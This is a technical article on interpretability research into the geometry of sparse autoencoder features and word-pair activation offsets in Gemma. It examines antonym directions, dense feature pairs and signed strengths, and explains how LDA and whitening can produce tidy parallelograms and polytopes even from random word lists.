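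One remedy is to multiply each decoder vector by its feature's typical strength before taking differences, because the length of a decoder vector on its own is largely a convention. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that for SAEs that penalise the sum of the feature strengths, penalising the lengths of the decoder vectors gives the same solutions, up to scaling, as fixing them.

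So the features' unit length probably isn't the main reason for the null result. A missing corner would interfere with the search far more, for example when an SAE has features for royal and female but none for queen.

### Looking for opposites

Opposites are simpler to search for than analogies because they involve two vectors instead of four. Researchers picked 20 pairs of features from Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs at layers 10 and 20 whose published descriptions had opposite meanings, such as happy and sad. When several features matched a word, the researchers compared every combination. If opposite meanings correspond to opposite directions, the cosine similarity between paired features should be close to −1.

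The antonym features didn't point in opposite directions. At both layers, the average cosine between antonyms was close to the average for 20 random pairs, for both encoder and decoder vectors. To check the method, the researchers also compared each feature's encoder vector with its own decoder vector. For the antonym features, the average cosine was 0.72 at layer 10 and 0.76 at layer 20, so the method could detect alignment where it existed.

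They then searched all pairs for the most strongly opposed vectors. The descriptions of these features had little to do with each other:

| Layer | Cosine | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.99 | the word "Great" in phrases and titles | measurements and unit conversions |
| 10 | −0.96 | sports injuries | celestial bodies and their influence on people |
| 20 | −0.99 | the beginning of a text | technical and programming terms |

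Chance alone would not produce pairs this opposed. Among 134 million pairs of random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the most opposed would have a cosine of about −0.12.

A small steering experiment agreed with the antonym result. The researchers added or subtracted feature vectors in Gemma's activations at layer 20 while it answered "How are you?", and GPT-4o judged the mood of 20 answers per setting. Adding the sad vector made 8 of the 20 answers sadder. Subtracting the happy vector made only 2 sadder, so it was not a substitute for adding the sad one. These numbers are rough because each setting had only 20 answers.

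### Should antonyms point in opposite directions?

Happy and sad are both adjectives, both describe emotions, and both fit in sentences such as "she looked happy". They differ in one respect and agree in most others. Suppose that they share a component of size s and differ along one axis, with happy at +v and sad at −v. The cosine between them is

(s² − v²) / (s² + v²)

The cosine is 0.6 if the shared part is twice as large as the opposed part, and 0 if the two are equal. It reaches −1 only when the words share nothing. Sad and happy could therefore have a cosine near zero even if a clear axis runs between them, and the cosine can't distinguish such a pair from two unrelated features. A better control than random pairs would be pairs from the same category that aren't opposites, such as happy and hungry.

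A better argument for expecting opposed vectors is that feature strengths can't be negative. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, point out that a standard SAE can't represent female as a negative amount of male, so it needs two features with vectors in opposite directions to cover both ends of the axis. In the toy experiments in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), when the data contained pairs of opposite directions, a non-negative SAE learned two decoder vectors 180 degrees apart for each pair, while an SAE with signed strengths learned one.

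Those pairs contained only the opposition. Dorrell's theory helps explain what changes when pairs also share content. He first considers data that vary along a single line. If the penalty on the strengths is small, the best bias for the SAE is the median. When more than half of the inputs sit at the minimum value, the median is the minimum, so all other inputs lie on one side of it and one feature is enough. Otherwise, inputs lie on both sides of the bias, and the best SAE has two features with exactly opposite decoder vectors.

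With more dimensions and enough features, the best solution has one feature for each direction from the bias in which there are data. If the bias is zero, happy is at (s, v) and sad is at (s, −v), where s is the part they share. The SAE therefore splits the axis into two features, as Zhu and colleagues argue, but the two vectors are opposite only if s is zero. They would also be opposite if a separate emotion feature represented the shared part, but each word would then need two active features instead of one, which the penalty discourages.

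The 20 antonym pairs are therefore weak evidence about whether Gemma has an axis from sad to happy. A more direct test would compare Gemma's activations on sentences that differ only in whether they contain "sad" or "happy".

### Two features for one line

The best evidence on which vectors do point in opposite directions comes from *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025), which studied the same family of SAEs. Most SAE features are active on very few tokens, but some are active on 10% to 50% of them. Sun and colleagues call these features dense, and found that they tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions.

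To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared each feature with every other one. They multiplied the cosine between the two encoder vectors by the cosine between the two decoder vectors, and took the highest product as the feature's score. The score approaches 1 when both cosines are close to −1. Two nearly identical features would also score highly, but they checked for such duplicates and found none. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in SAEs that keep only the K largest strengths, and in GPT-2 as well as Gemma.

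They interpret the two features as together encoding a position along one line, with each covering one side. This agrees with Dorrell's theory, which also explains why dense features are rarely active on more than half of all tokens. Some of the lines are easy to name. For instance, several in early layers track how far the current token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph.

Something in the activations produces the lines, although the use of two opposed vectors for each line comes from the SAE. Sun and colleagues removed the directions spanned by dense features from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned dense features again.

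Dense features are also hard to describe, which could account for the odd pairings in the table. In one text, one end of a pair at layer 12 was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Pushing the activation towards one end shifted Gemma's continuation towards the matching topic. Sun and colleagues had a language model judge which end a continuation resembled. For 11 such pairs, its judgement was uncertain in 2% to 5% of cases when it was given examples from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. Any fixed description of such a feature will look arbitrary, so the descriptions of a pair will look unrelated.

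Another possible explanation is superposition. The descriptions could be correct and the features unrelated, but sharing a direction with opposite signs, as in the scheme h = f₁ − f₂. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found this arrangement in a toy model, where the vectors for two different features had a cosine of −0.9998. But the scheme depends on both features being rare. If each were independently active on 30% of inputs, both would be active and interfere on 9% of them, whereas the two sides of a single line are never active together. Superposition is therefore a more reasonable explanation for opposed features that are rarely active than for dense pairs. The activation frequencies of the features in the table would help decide between the two explanations. Since nearly exact opposition is common among dense features, the better guess is that each pair is the two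 sides of one line. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features they found.

### Allowing negative strengths

If the opposed pairs come from the ban on negative strengths, lifting the ban should remove them, and Dorrell reports that it does. The design that allows negative strengths, which Zhu and colleagues call AbsTopK, keeps the K strengths with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative. Using sentences that differed only in "man" or "woman", Zhu and colleagues found a single feature that was positive for man and negative for woman.

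If king and queen activate such a feature the way man and woman do, both offsets contain the same change in the same coordinate, and the four codes can form a parallelogram. A search among decoder vectors would still miss this feature, because the gender axis has only one vector and no second one to subtract. Zhu and colleagues show the feature for man and woman as a case study, so it is still unknown how many relations behave this way.

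It is also unclear whether signed strengths make SAEs better in general. Zhu and colleagues found that signed strengths gave lower reconstruction error than TopK, the version that keeps only positive strengths, at most of the sparsity levels they tested in four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that signed strengths gave higher error than TopK in both language models it covers, and suggests that differences in training are the reason.

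### Structure in where features lie

Li and colleagues found mostly noise when they looked for relations, but plenty of structure at larger scales. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and grouped the features of a layer 12 SAE by how often they were active in the same stretch of 256 tokens. Features that are active together also have decoder vectors that lie close together. One group covers code and mathematics, for example, and another covers short messages and dialogue. Two measures of this agreement exceeded what randomised data would give by 954 and 74 standard deviations. The decoder vectors also spread further in some directions than in others. Their variance along successive principal axes falls roughly as a power law, with a slope of −0.47 at layer 12, compared with about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24. The model's activations show a much weaker power law, so this shape is a property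 of the SAE's dictionary more than of the activations.

In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), Jake Mendel had already argued that such structure matters. Mendel imagines a perfect SAE, one with no reconstruction error and an accurate description of every feature. Someone who relied on superposition alone could then explain an activation space by listing the features, saying when each is active, and adding that their directions could be any nearly perpendicular set. If that explanation were complete, a copy of the space with the features in other positions would work just as well.

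Mendel's main counterexample is the circle of weekdays, around which the seven days lie in order. It would be unremarkable if they only had similar vectors or shared a plane. But a list of features, even with the times at which they are active, doesn't show that Tuesday belongs between Monday and Wednesday. Two-dimensional maps of SAE features are further evidence, because they show rich arrangements, whereas leftover noise would look like a random scatter. So is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones whose positions reflect their meanings. The full decoder matrix would preserve all this information, but Mendel objects that providing it would no more explain the space than providing the model's weights would.

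Mendel describes three ways to fill the gap:

1. There may be no general theory, only separate explanations for each circle, cluster and other shape.
2. A theory of how features are arranged might be added to superposition. One candidate is a tree in which broad features branch into narrower ones, though a tree doesn't explain a circle.
3. A new theory might replace superposition and explain the success of SAEs as a side effect. In a space where distance measures difference in meaning, a sentence about blue boats would lie near other sentences about boats and near sentences about blue things. An SAE could find both clusters even though neither is a basic part of how the space works.

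Finding a parallelogram among decoder vectors would further support Mendel's view, because superposition alone gives no reason to expect four features to form one. Finding none wouldn't count against the view, because it doesn't predict parallelograms in particular.

The argument has two weak points. First, Mendel acknowledges that a more sophisticated account of superposition could include correlations between features, and these may explain more than the argument assumes. Li and colleagues' groups follow co-occurrence closely, and theories of word embeddings derive both parallelograms and curves from how often words appear near each other. Co-occurrence might also explain the order of the weekdays. Second, some of the evidence may come from the SAE instead of the model. Dorrell shows that SAE training splits a broad feature into narrower ones whenever the narrow ones are active only together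 with the broad one, so splitting is weak evidence about whether the model keeps a separate direction for the broad concept.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) provides newer support for Mendel. Individual features differed considerably from one SAE to another, but the geometric structures they encoded together were highly consistent, so the geometry is less likely to be an accident of one training run. To test Mendel's further claim, that a model could make less use of a space with its features in the wrong places, researchers would have to move features and measure the effect on the model's output.

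## Removing word length and other distractors from Gemma's activations

After their search among decoder vectors found mostly noise, Li and colleagues turned to word pairs with known relations. For each pair, they subtracted Gemma 2 2B's activations for one word from those for the other. Offsets for the same relation were widely scattered at first, but formed much tighter clusters after LDA. This is their main evidence that distractors hide relational structure inside Gemma. The strength of this evidence depends on what LDA does to the vectors, because LDA uses the relation labels to choose its directions and also changes the distances between points.

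### Word pairs with known relations

The pairs came from word lists compiled for *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). The lists include 197 countries with their capitals, 2,398 pairs of antonyms and 2,881 pairs of synonyms, as well as verb tenses, plurals and translations from English into three other languages. Li and colleagues don't say which relations they used or what text surrounded each word when they recorded its activation.

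They call a shared offset a function vector, but the paper that supplied the pairs uses that name for something else. Its function vectors are sums of the average outputs of selected attention heads. Adding one to an activation makes the model carry out a task, such as giving the antonym of a word. Antonyms also show why such a vector can't be a plain offset. If the same offset v led from each word to its opposite, then

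big + v = small and small + v = big

If adding the same offset v turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", then 2v would be 0 and the two words would have the same vector. Yet one function vector makes the model produce antonyms in both directions. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* also reports that adding a function vector has almost no effect in late layers, whereas a plain offset should work equally well there. The better "function vectors" that Li and colleagues report in their abstract are therefore better offsets, not function vectors in this sense.

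Antonyms also limit what LDA can do. If a list contains both "big, small" and "small, big", their offsets are r and −r, and a linear projection can map these to the same point only by sending both to zero. A perfectly tight cluster of antonym offsets would therefore mean that the projection had removed the relation.

### Word length in the largest component

Li and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the offsets to two dimensions for plotting. PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on, without using the relation labels. In the PCA plot, Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern are far from forming a trapezoid. The horizontal axis corresponds mainly to word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three names.

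The evidence for this reading of the axis is a plot in an appendix. At layer 0, the first principal component of the differences changes roughly linearly with the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. The length differences range from −10 to 10, and the component values from about −30 to 30.

The last token is shorter than the word when the tokeniser splits the word. If it split "Liechtenstein" into "Liechten" and "stein", for example, the last token would have five letters and the word 13. Longer words also tend to be rarer, so the component might partly track how common a word is. Li and colleagues compare it only with length, so they don't rule this out. They add in the journal version that the distractors "were not always interpretable", so length is the clearest example but not the only distractor.

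If b − a equals d − c in all 2,304 dimensions, the two offsets remain equal in every linear projection. A badly broken parallelogram in a two-dimensional plot therefore means that the full activations don't form one either. A clean parallelogram in the plot is weaker evidence that they do, because the offsets may still differ in directions that the projection dropped.

### An example with three countries

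The earlier word-length example had one coordinate for whether a word is a capital and another for its number of letters. Adding a third coordinate for the country it refers to gives a full vector for each word.

| Word | Capital | Country | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Vienna | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Switzerland | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Bern | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Cuba | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Havana | 1 | 3 | 6 |

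Subtracting each country from its capital gives

- Vienna − Austria = (1, 0, −1)
- Bern − Switzerland = (1, 0, −7)
- Havana − Cuba = (1, 0, 2)

The country coordinate cancels and only the change in length varies, so the first principal component of these three offsets is word length.

The first two offsets have a cosine of 0.8, as before, because both capitals are shorter than their countries and the distractor happens to push the offsets in similar directions. The cosine between the last two is

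(1 − 14) / (√50 × √5) ≈ −0.82

By this measure, the step from Switzerland to Bern is nearly the opposite of the step from Cuba to Havana. A distractor can also raise the agreement between two offsets as well as lower it. If every capital were two letters shorter than its country, the length direction would make the offsets look more alike, and removing it would reduce their apparent agreement.

Word length also makes the nearest-neighbour test fail. Vienna − Austria + Switzerland is (1, 2, 10), and the closest word is Switzerland, at a distance of 1.41. If the three words in the question are excluded, the closest is Havana, at 4.12, while Bern is 6 away. Dropping the letters coordinate changes the result to (1, 2), which is Bern's position. All three offsets become (1, 0), every cosine between them is 1, and Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern form the corners of a square.

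### Projecting out one known direction

In a real activation, no single coordinate counts letters, so the length direction first has to be estimated. One way is to record activations for many words that aren't in the analogies and fit each coordinate as a straight-line function of word length. The slopes form a vector. Dividing it by its own length gives a unit vector u, and the projection is

r′ = r − (u · r) u

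This subtracts the part of each offset that lies along u. Gemma's activations keep 2,303 of their 2,304 dimensions, and differences perpendicular to u don't change.

The word-length direction doesn't have to be perpendicular to the capital direction. If the cosine between them were 0.5, projecting out word length would also remove part of the capital direction, leaving a vector with about 87% of the original norm. But every country-to-capital offset would lose the same part, so offsets that differed only along the word-length direction would still become equal.

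The most direct test of the claim about word length would compare removing length alone with removing a random direction. If length breaks the trapezoid, only removing length should repair it. Li and colleagues report no such comparison. They used LDA, which removes nearly everything, so the improvement could come from discarding length or any of the other information.

Projecting out a distractor's direction requires knowing what the distractor is, which limits the method here because some distractors had no clear interpretation. LDA instead treats as noise anything that varies among pairs with the same relation.

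### How LDA chooses directions

LDA needs a label for each data point. Here the points are offsets and the labels are relations. Suppose there are K relations, with n_k pairs for relation k. Write m_k for the average offset of relation k and m for the average of all the offsets. The within-class scatter adds up how far offsets lie from the average for their own relation:

S_W = Σ_k Σ_(r in k) (r − m_k)(r − m_k)ᵀ

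The between-class scatter adds up how far those averages lie from the overall average:

S_B = Σ_k n_k (m_k − m)(m_k − m)ᵀ

Both are matrices with 2,304 rows and columns. Li and colleagues call the first kind of variation noise and the second signal. *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley, 2019) explains that the two matrices add up to the total scatter, and that some definitions leave out the factor n_k.

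To get the scatter along one direction w, multiply the matrix by w on both sides. Each term of wᵀS_W w is then the square of w · (r − m_k), which is how far an offset lies from its relation's average along w. A good direction has a lot of scatter between relations and little within them, so LDA maximises the ratio

J(w) = (wᵀS_B w) / (wᵀS_W w)

Making w ten times longer multiplies the top and bottom by 100 and leaves J unchanged. The length of w is therefore free, and it is convenient to fix the bottom at 1. *Eigenvalue and Generalized Eigenvalue Problems* (2019) restates the problem this way: maximise wᵀS_B w subject to wᵀS_W w = 1. The standard method for maximising under a constraint introduces a multiplier λ and looks for a point where the derivative of

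wᵀS_B w − λ(wᵀS_W w − 1)

is zero. Differentiating with respect to w gives 2S_B w − 2λS_W w = 0, or

S_B w = λ S_W w

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, with S_W w on the right where an ordinary one would have w. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ and using the constraint gives wᵀS_B w = λ, so λ is the value of J for that direction. The best direction is the solution with the largest λ, the second-best has the next largest, and so on.

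At most K − 1 of these directions can be useful. For any w, the vector S_B w is a weighted sum of the K differences m_k − m. These differences sum to zero when each is multiplied by n_k, so they span at most K − 1 dimensions, and the remaining directions have λ = 0. Five relations, for example, give at most four useful LDA directions. Li and colleagues plot results for up to ten dimensions, which implies that they used at least 11 relations.

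LDA keeps ten directions that separate the relations, about 0.4% of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, and discards the rest. It therefore removes much more than a few unwanted directions.

### When some directions have no scatter

A small example shows how LDA reduces the influence of word length and how it can fail. The example keeps only the capital and letters coordinates from the table above and adds a second relation, singular to plural, with three pairs. "Car" gains one letter in the plural, "box" gains two and "man" gains none.

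| Relation | Offsets (capital, letters) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | (1, −1), (1, −7), (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Singular to plural | (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The difference between the two averages is (1, −3). Sorting offsets along that direction would rely mostly on word length and would wrongly place Havana − Cuba among the plurals.

Within each relation, the capital coordinate never varies, while the letters coordinate has a total squared deviation of 44, so LDA should favour the capital coordinate. But because the capital coordinate has zero within-class scatter, S_W is singular (it has no inverse). J therefore involves division by zero, and the equation has no ordinary solution.

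The usual remedy is a ridge term, a small constant ε added to the within-class scatter in every direction:

S_B w = λ (S_W + εI) w

Here I is the identity matrix. With two relations, the solution is proportional to (S_W + εI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₂). In the example this is (1/ε, −3/(44 + ε)), and setting ε = 1 gives (1, −1/15). Length had three times the weight of the capital coordinate in the difference between the averages, and now has a fifteenth of the weight. Along the new direction, country-to-capital offsets fall between 0.87 and 1.47 and plural offsets between −0.13 and 0, so the two relations no longer overlap.

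Length disappears from the solution as ε shrinks towards zero. Increasing ε weakens the effect of S_W until the solution returns to (1, −3) and LDA no longer downweights the distractor.

The example also shows that LDA doesn't take meaning into account. It keeps some weight on length because capitals here tend to be shorter than their countries and plurals longer than their singulars, so length helps to tell the relations apart. In a real dataset, where every coordinate is noisy, keeping some of that weight would be useful. LDA removes variation within relations, which amounts to removing meaningless information only when that information doesn't differ systematically between relations.

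S_W can easily be singular for Gemma's activations. With N offsets from K relations, it has at most N − K independent directions. Ten relations with 197 pairs each would give 1,970 offsets and at most 1,960 such directions, leaving at least 344 of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions with no within-class scatter. Along each of those, all 197 offsets for a relation would have the same value. This agreement would result from having too few pairs, so it wouldn't be evidence of how Gemma represents capitals. The longer lists, such as antonyms and synonyms, could provide enough pairs to avoid the problem. Li and colleagues don't say how many pairs they used or whether they added a ridge term.

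### Distances after LDA

The constraint wᵀS_W w = 1 also sets the scale of each LDA coordinate. To bring the scatter to 1, w has to be long in directions where offsets for the same relation barely differ, which stretches the data, and short in directions where they differ a lot, which compresses it.

This is equivalent to doing two things in turn. The first is whitening the offsets by their within-class scatter:

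z = S_W^(−1/2) r

Offsets for the same relation then have the same scatter in every direction and no correlations. The second step is to run PCA on the relations' averages, counting each according to its number of pairs. After whitening, the squared distance between two offsets is

(r₁ − r₂)ᵀ S_W⁻¹ (r₁ − r₂)

instead of the ordinary (r₁ − r₂)ᵀ(r₁ − r₂).

Rescaling can greatly change the cosine and the Euclidean gap between offsets without removing any information about length. If we divide the letters coordinate in the three-country example by ten, the offsets for Bern and Havana become (1, −0.7) and (1, 0.2). Their cosine rises from −0.82 to 0.69, and the gap between them falls from 9 to 0.9. Some of the improvement in the cosine or the gap after LDA therefore comes from the choice of units, so it doesn't measure how much of the relation lies in a clean subspace of the model's own space.

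Li and colleagues describe LDA as projecting the data onto a subspace "orthogonal to" the distractors. An orthogonal projection, like the one that removes u, preserves distances inside the subspace and never increases any distance. LDA generally has neither property. Its directions are usually not perpendicular to one another, because the equation only makes them uncorrelated within relations. One can use LDA only to choose the subspace, then project the original offsets onto perpendicular unit vectors that span it. Any parallelogram found this way would have the model's own lengths and angles, at least within the subspace.

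LDA uses distances other than the model's. One defence of this is that a transformer's later layers begin by multiplying activations by learned matrices, and such a matrix could perform the same rescaling. A later layer could therefore, in principle, cleanly read off any relation that is clean after LDA. But the parallelogram was originally appealing because plain subtraction and addition would be enough, with no need to learn new coordinates first. A clean result after LDA supports only the much weaker claim that some linear map makes the offsets agree.

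### How well the relations separate

Li and colleagues judge the improvement mostly from plots comparing PCA with LDA at layers 0 and 12. They say that LDA "dramatically improves" both the clusters and the parallelograms. Their only numerical measure is the silhouette score, a standard gauge of how well points fall into clusters. They don't report the average cosine between offsets, the Euclidean gap or nearest-neighbour accuracy.

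To compute the score for one offset, let α be its average distance to the other offsets for the same relation, and β its average distance to the offsets of the nearest other relation. The score is

(β − α) / max(α, β)

An offset's score is close to 1 if the offset lies deep within its own cluster, 0 if it lies on the border between two, and negative if it is closer to another cluster than to its own. The score for the whole arrangement is the average over all offsets. In the example with capitals and plurals, this average rises from 0.14 before LDA to 0.79 after LDA with ε = 1.

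Li and colleagues plot the score for two to ten LDA dimensions at each of the two layers. Their axis runs from −0.1 to 0.5, so even the best arrangement is only moderately well separated. At 0.5, offsets are about twice as far from the nearest other relation as from their own. The relations were easier to separate at layer 12 than at layer 0, and Li and colleagues suggest that Gemma begins to develop a "concept-level understanding" of the input by the middle layers.

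That is plausible, and the architecture also contributes in a simpler way. When a word consists of several tokens, its last token starts out with information about only a fragment of the word. Attention has to bring in the earlier fragments before the activation can represent a particular country or city, and far more attention layers have run by layer 12 than by layer 0. Repeating the comparison with only single-token words would show how much of the difference between layers comes from combining fragments.

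The silhouette score is also biased here, because it is higher when distances between relations are large and distances within them are small, which is almost exactly what LDA maximises. If the same pairs are used to fit LDA and to compute the score, a high score partly measures how flexible LDA is. Comparing the layers is somewhat safer than relying on the scores themselves, because both layers have the same number of dimensions and would presumably use the same pairs.

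The score also doesn't show whether each country is paired with its own capital, a problem that Fournier and colleagues found with word2vec offsets. LDA makes this problem worse because it works on offsets, in which the identity of the country largely cancels, so the ratio J does not reward keeping Austria and Switzerland apart. In the three-country example, the country coordinate is zero in every offset and LDA gives it no weight. Apart from the small remaining effect of length, all the countries then land on one point and all the capitals on another. The offsets agree almost perfectly, but the square has collapsed to a line, and a nearest-neighbour test could tell Bern from Vienna or Havana only by length.

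### Testing on pairs that LDA has not seen

Finding a projection that makes two offsets match is trivial. Projecting out the direction of r₁ − r₂ makes any two offsets r₁ and r₂ identical, so any four words can be turned into a parallelogram by removing one dimension out of 2,304. The same procedure makes all 197 country-to-capital offsets identical by removing at most 196 dimensions, and it would work just as well if the capitals were matched to countries at random.

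In the three-country example, the offsets for Austria and Switzerland differ by (0, 0, 6), which points along word length. Projecting out this direction necessarily makes those two offsets equal. It also turns Havana − Cuba into the same offset, (1, 0, 0), although Cuba was not used to choose the direction. This match was not guaranteed, so it is evidence that the direction carries a distractor common to all three pairs.

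For Gemma, the corresponding test would be to fit LDA on some of the word pairs and measure the clusters, cosines and gaps on the others. Neither version of the paper reports such a test. Li and colleagues describe only one split into training and test data, an 80–20 split for a different experiment in which a classifier predicts an SAE feature's group from its decoder vector. Their project code is public, so adding a held-out test should be fairly easy.

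Choosing what to hold out would need some care because several lists in the dataset involve countries, including the lists of capitals, currencies, landmarks and national parks. If Austria and Vienna were in the test set but Austria and its currency were in the training set, LDA's training data would already include Austria's activation. A stricter split would keep every word in the test set out of training.

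Leaving out an entire relation would test whether different relations share the same distractors. The abstract calls the distractors "global", which suggests that the same directions interfere with many relations. If so, directions learned from plurals and verb tenses should also interfere with capitals. Ordinary LDA isn't suited to this test because it keeps only the K − 1 directions that separate the relations it was trained on, and these may not include the one for capitals. But a researcher could estimate S_W from the other relations, find the few directions with the most scatter, and project only those out of the country-to-capital offsets. If this improved the agreement between offsets for true country and capital pairs more than removing random directions did, it would indicate that the distractors are shared.

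The experiment indicates that word length accounts for much of the largest component of variation among activation offsets at layer 0. Offsets for the same relation also cluster more tightly in some combinations of directions than in the PCA view. It is unknown how far either result extends to new words.

### From activations to SAE features

This doesn't change the null result among decoder vectors, but it suggests a way to work around the lack of relation labels for SAE features. A decoder vector has the same 2,304 coordinates as the activations it helps to reconstruct, so a researcher could use labelled word pairs to find the distractor directions at one layer, remove them from the decoder vectors of an SAE trained on that layer, and repeat the clustering. Projecting out a few directions would be better than full LDA, which would reduce all 16,384 decoder vectors to perhaps ten dimensions,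 where many unrelated vectors would be close together by chance.

In 2025 researchers tried LDA on codes instead, in a toy experiment with synthetic family trees. They compared representations of the parent, sibling, spouse, uncle and grandparent relations. Even before LDA, the relations fell into two blocks, one for the nuclear family and one for in-laws. The average cosine similarity was about 0.72 within a block and 0.18 between blocks. They then used LDA to remove distractors from 64-dimensional codes and plotted the result with t-SNE, which maps points to two dimensions while keeping close neighbours close. Clustering within the nuclear-family block gave three tight groups, which matched parent and child, siblings, and grandparents.

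Those groups are weak evidence of hidden structure. LDA needs labels, and if the labels were the relations themselves, it was fitted to separate the same groups that the researchers then found. With five relations as labels, it would also have reduced the 64 dimensions to at most four. t-SNE can also make groups look more distinct than they are, because it doesn't preserve the distances between them.

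In a test closer to analogy arithmetic, the same study fitted a linear formula that predicts the representation of "uncle" from those of "parent" and "sibling". Its mean squared error was about 1 or less, compared with about 7 or more for a random target, which makes sense because an uncle is often a parent's brother. But a parallelogram is a stricter condition, since it allows only the addition of a fixed offset, whereas a fitted linear formula can also multiply and mix coordinates. The data were also synthetic, so the result shows that codes can combine relations in this way, but not that the codes of an SAE trained on Gemma do.

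## Random concepts that pass the same geometric tests

A projection fitted to labelled words can produce a tidy shape even if the labels are meaningless. One group reported that categories such as animal, mammal and bird have an orderly geometry in Gemma, but another group then got much the same plots from lists of unrelated words. The first group's method combined whitening with a version of LDA, so the criticism also applies to the word-pair clusters that LDA produced from Gemma's activations.

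### Right angles between concepts

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, which have 2,048 dimensions and cover a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with that token's unembedding vector. They reasoned that adding a vector for "animal" to the activation should raise the scores of all animal words equally, since otherwise it would favour some animals over others, such as mammals over birds. Every animal word should therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector, and every other word should have a dot product of zero.

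Let ℓ_animal be this vector, scaled so that the shared dot product equals its squared length. Park and colleagues derive several right angles, including

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal) = 0

The parent relation, on the upper line, means that the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a perpendicular vector that narrows the concept to mammals. The sibling relation, on the lower line, means that moving from mammal to bird doesn't change the amount of "animal". The vectors for mammal, bird and fish should also form the corners of a triangle, with each category's words gathered at its corner. For more categories, the shape is a polytope, a flat-sided figure in any number of dimensions.

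The right angles appear only after whitening. If γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, the whitened vector is

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

This whitening gives the vectors for the whole vocabulary a variance of 1 in every direction and, unlike the whitening in LDA, uses no labels. When Park and colleagues centred the vectors without whitening them, the right angles disappeared.

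They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector with a variant of LDA that looks for a direction along which the category's words have a high average and little spread. They fitted the vector on 70% of the words and measured how far the other 30% projected onto it, on a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled which vector belonged to which word, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

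The paper also reports an intervention on Gemma. Adding the vector from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. Whatever the context, the change in log-odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between the two tokens' vectors, and the concept vectors came from the same words. The result therefore follows from the geometry and doesn't test whether Gemma's layers use it.

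### Sadness, joy and nonsense

In their first post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, the critics ran the original code on six lists of emotion words and five lists of about 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". The lists of unrelated words gave similar right angles and polytopes. Words for joy were also centred near zero on the sadness axis, where the critics expected negative values because joy and sadness are opposites. The fuller reply, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, ICLR 2025 blog track), added that random, untrained unembedding vectors produce the same shapes.

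The polytope finding is weak evidence because any three points not on one line form a triangle, and any four not in one plane form a tetrahedron. A better test measures how far apart the corners are and how tightly the words cluster around them. A reader who repeated the experiment with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also got polytopes, but with corners closer to the centre than those of the animal categories.

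Nonsense words separate from the rest of the vocabulary only because they were used to define the axis on which they are measured. After whitening, token vectors have an average squared length of 2,048. Suppose that 100 unrelated tokens have perpendicular vectors of this length. Their average has a dot product of about 20.5 with each of them and a length of about 4.5, so each token projects to about 4.5 along the direction of the average. The rest of the vocabulary is spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 1, so the 100 tokens stand far apart from it. A word from the same nonsense list that was left out of the average would land near zero, so this artefact fails the held-out test that the WordNet categories passed.

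### What whitening does to any set of vectors

Golechha and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, with separate cases for small and large vocabularies. Let k be the number of vectors and n the number of dimensions.

If k is no larger than n, put the vectors in the rows of a matrix X and assume that none is a combination of the others. Leaving out centring for now, whitening uses the matrix C = XᵀX/k, and the dot products between the whitened vectors are

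X C⁺ Xᵀ = k I

where C⁺ is the inverse of C within the directions that the vectors span. The identity matrix I has zeros off its diagonal, so all the whitened vectors are perpendicular and equally long, whatever their original arrangement.

The critics illustrate this with six tokens, a to f, and invented categories. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and a is the only "lant". After whitening, scale the six vectors to length 1 and represent each category by the average of its tokens. The blegg vector has a dot product of 1/3 with the lant vector and also 1/3 with itself, so

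ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 0

and a made-up hierarchy passes the test for the parent relation. (The critics add the token vectors instead of averaging them, which would give 1 − 3 = −2, so the average is needed here.) Centring changes the details slightly. The k vectors become the corners of a regular simplex, the equivalent of an equilateral triangle in more dimensions, and the cosine between any two is −1/(k − 1). The parent relation still holds exactly.

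This kind of whitening can destroy approximate parallelograms. If four words nearly form a parallelogram but don't quite lie in one plane, whitening them using only their own covariance turns them into a regular tetrahedron. The offsets woman − man and queen − king then have a cosine of zero, even if it was 0.99 before. An exact parallelogram remains a parallelogram because every linear transformation keeps equal offsets equal.

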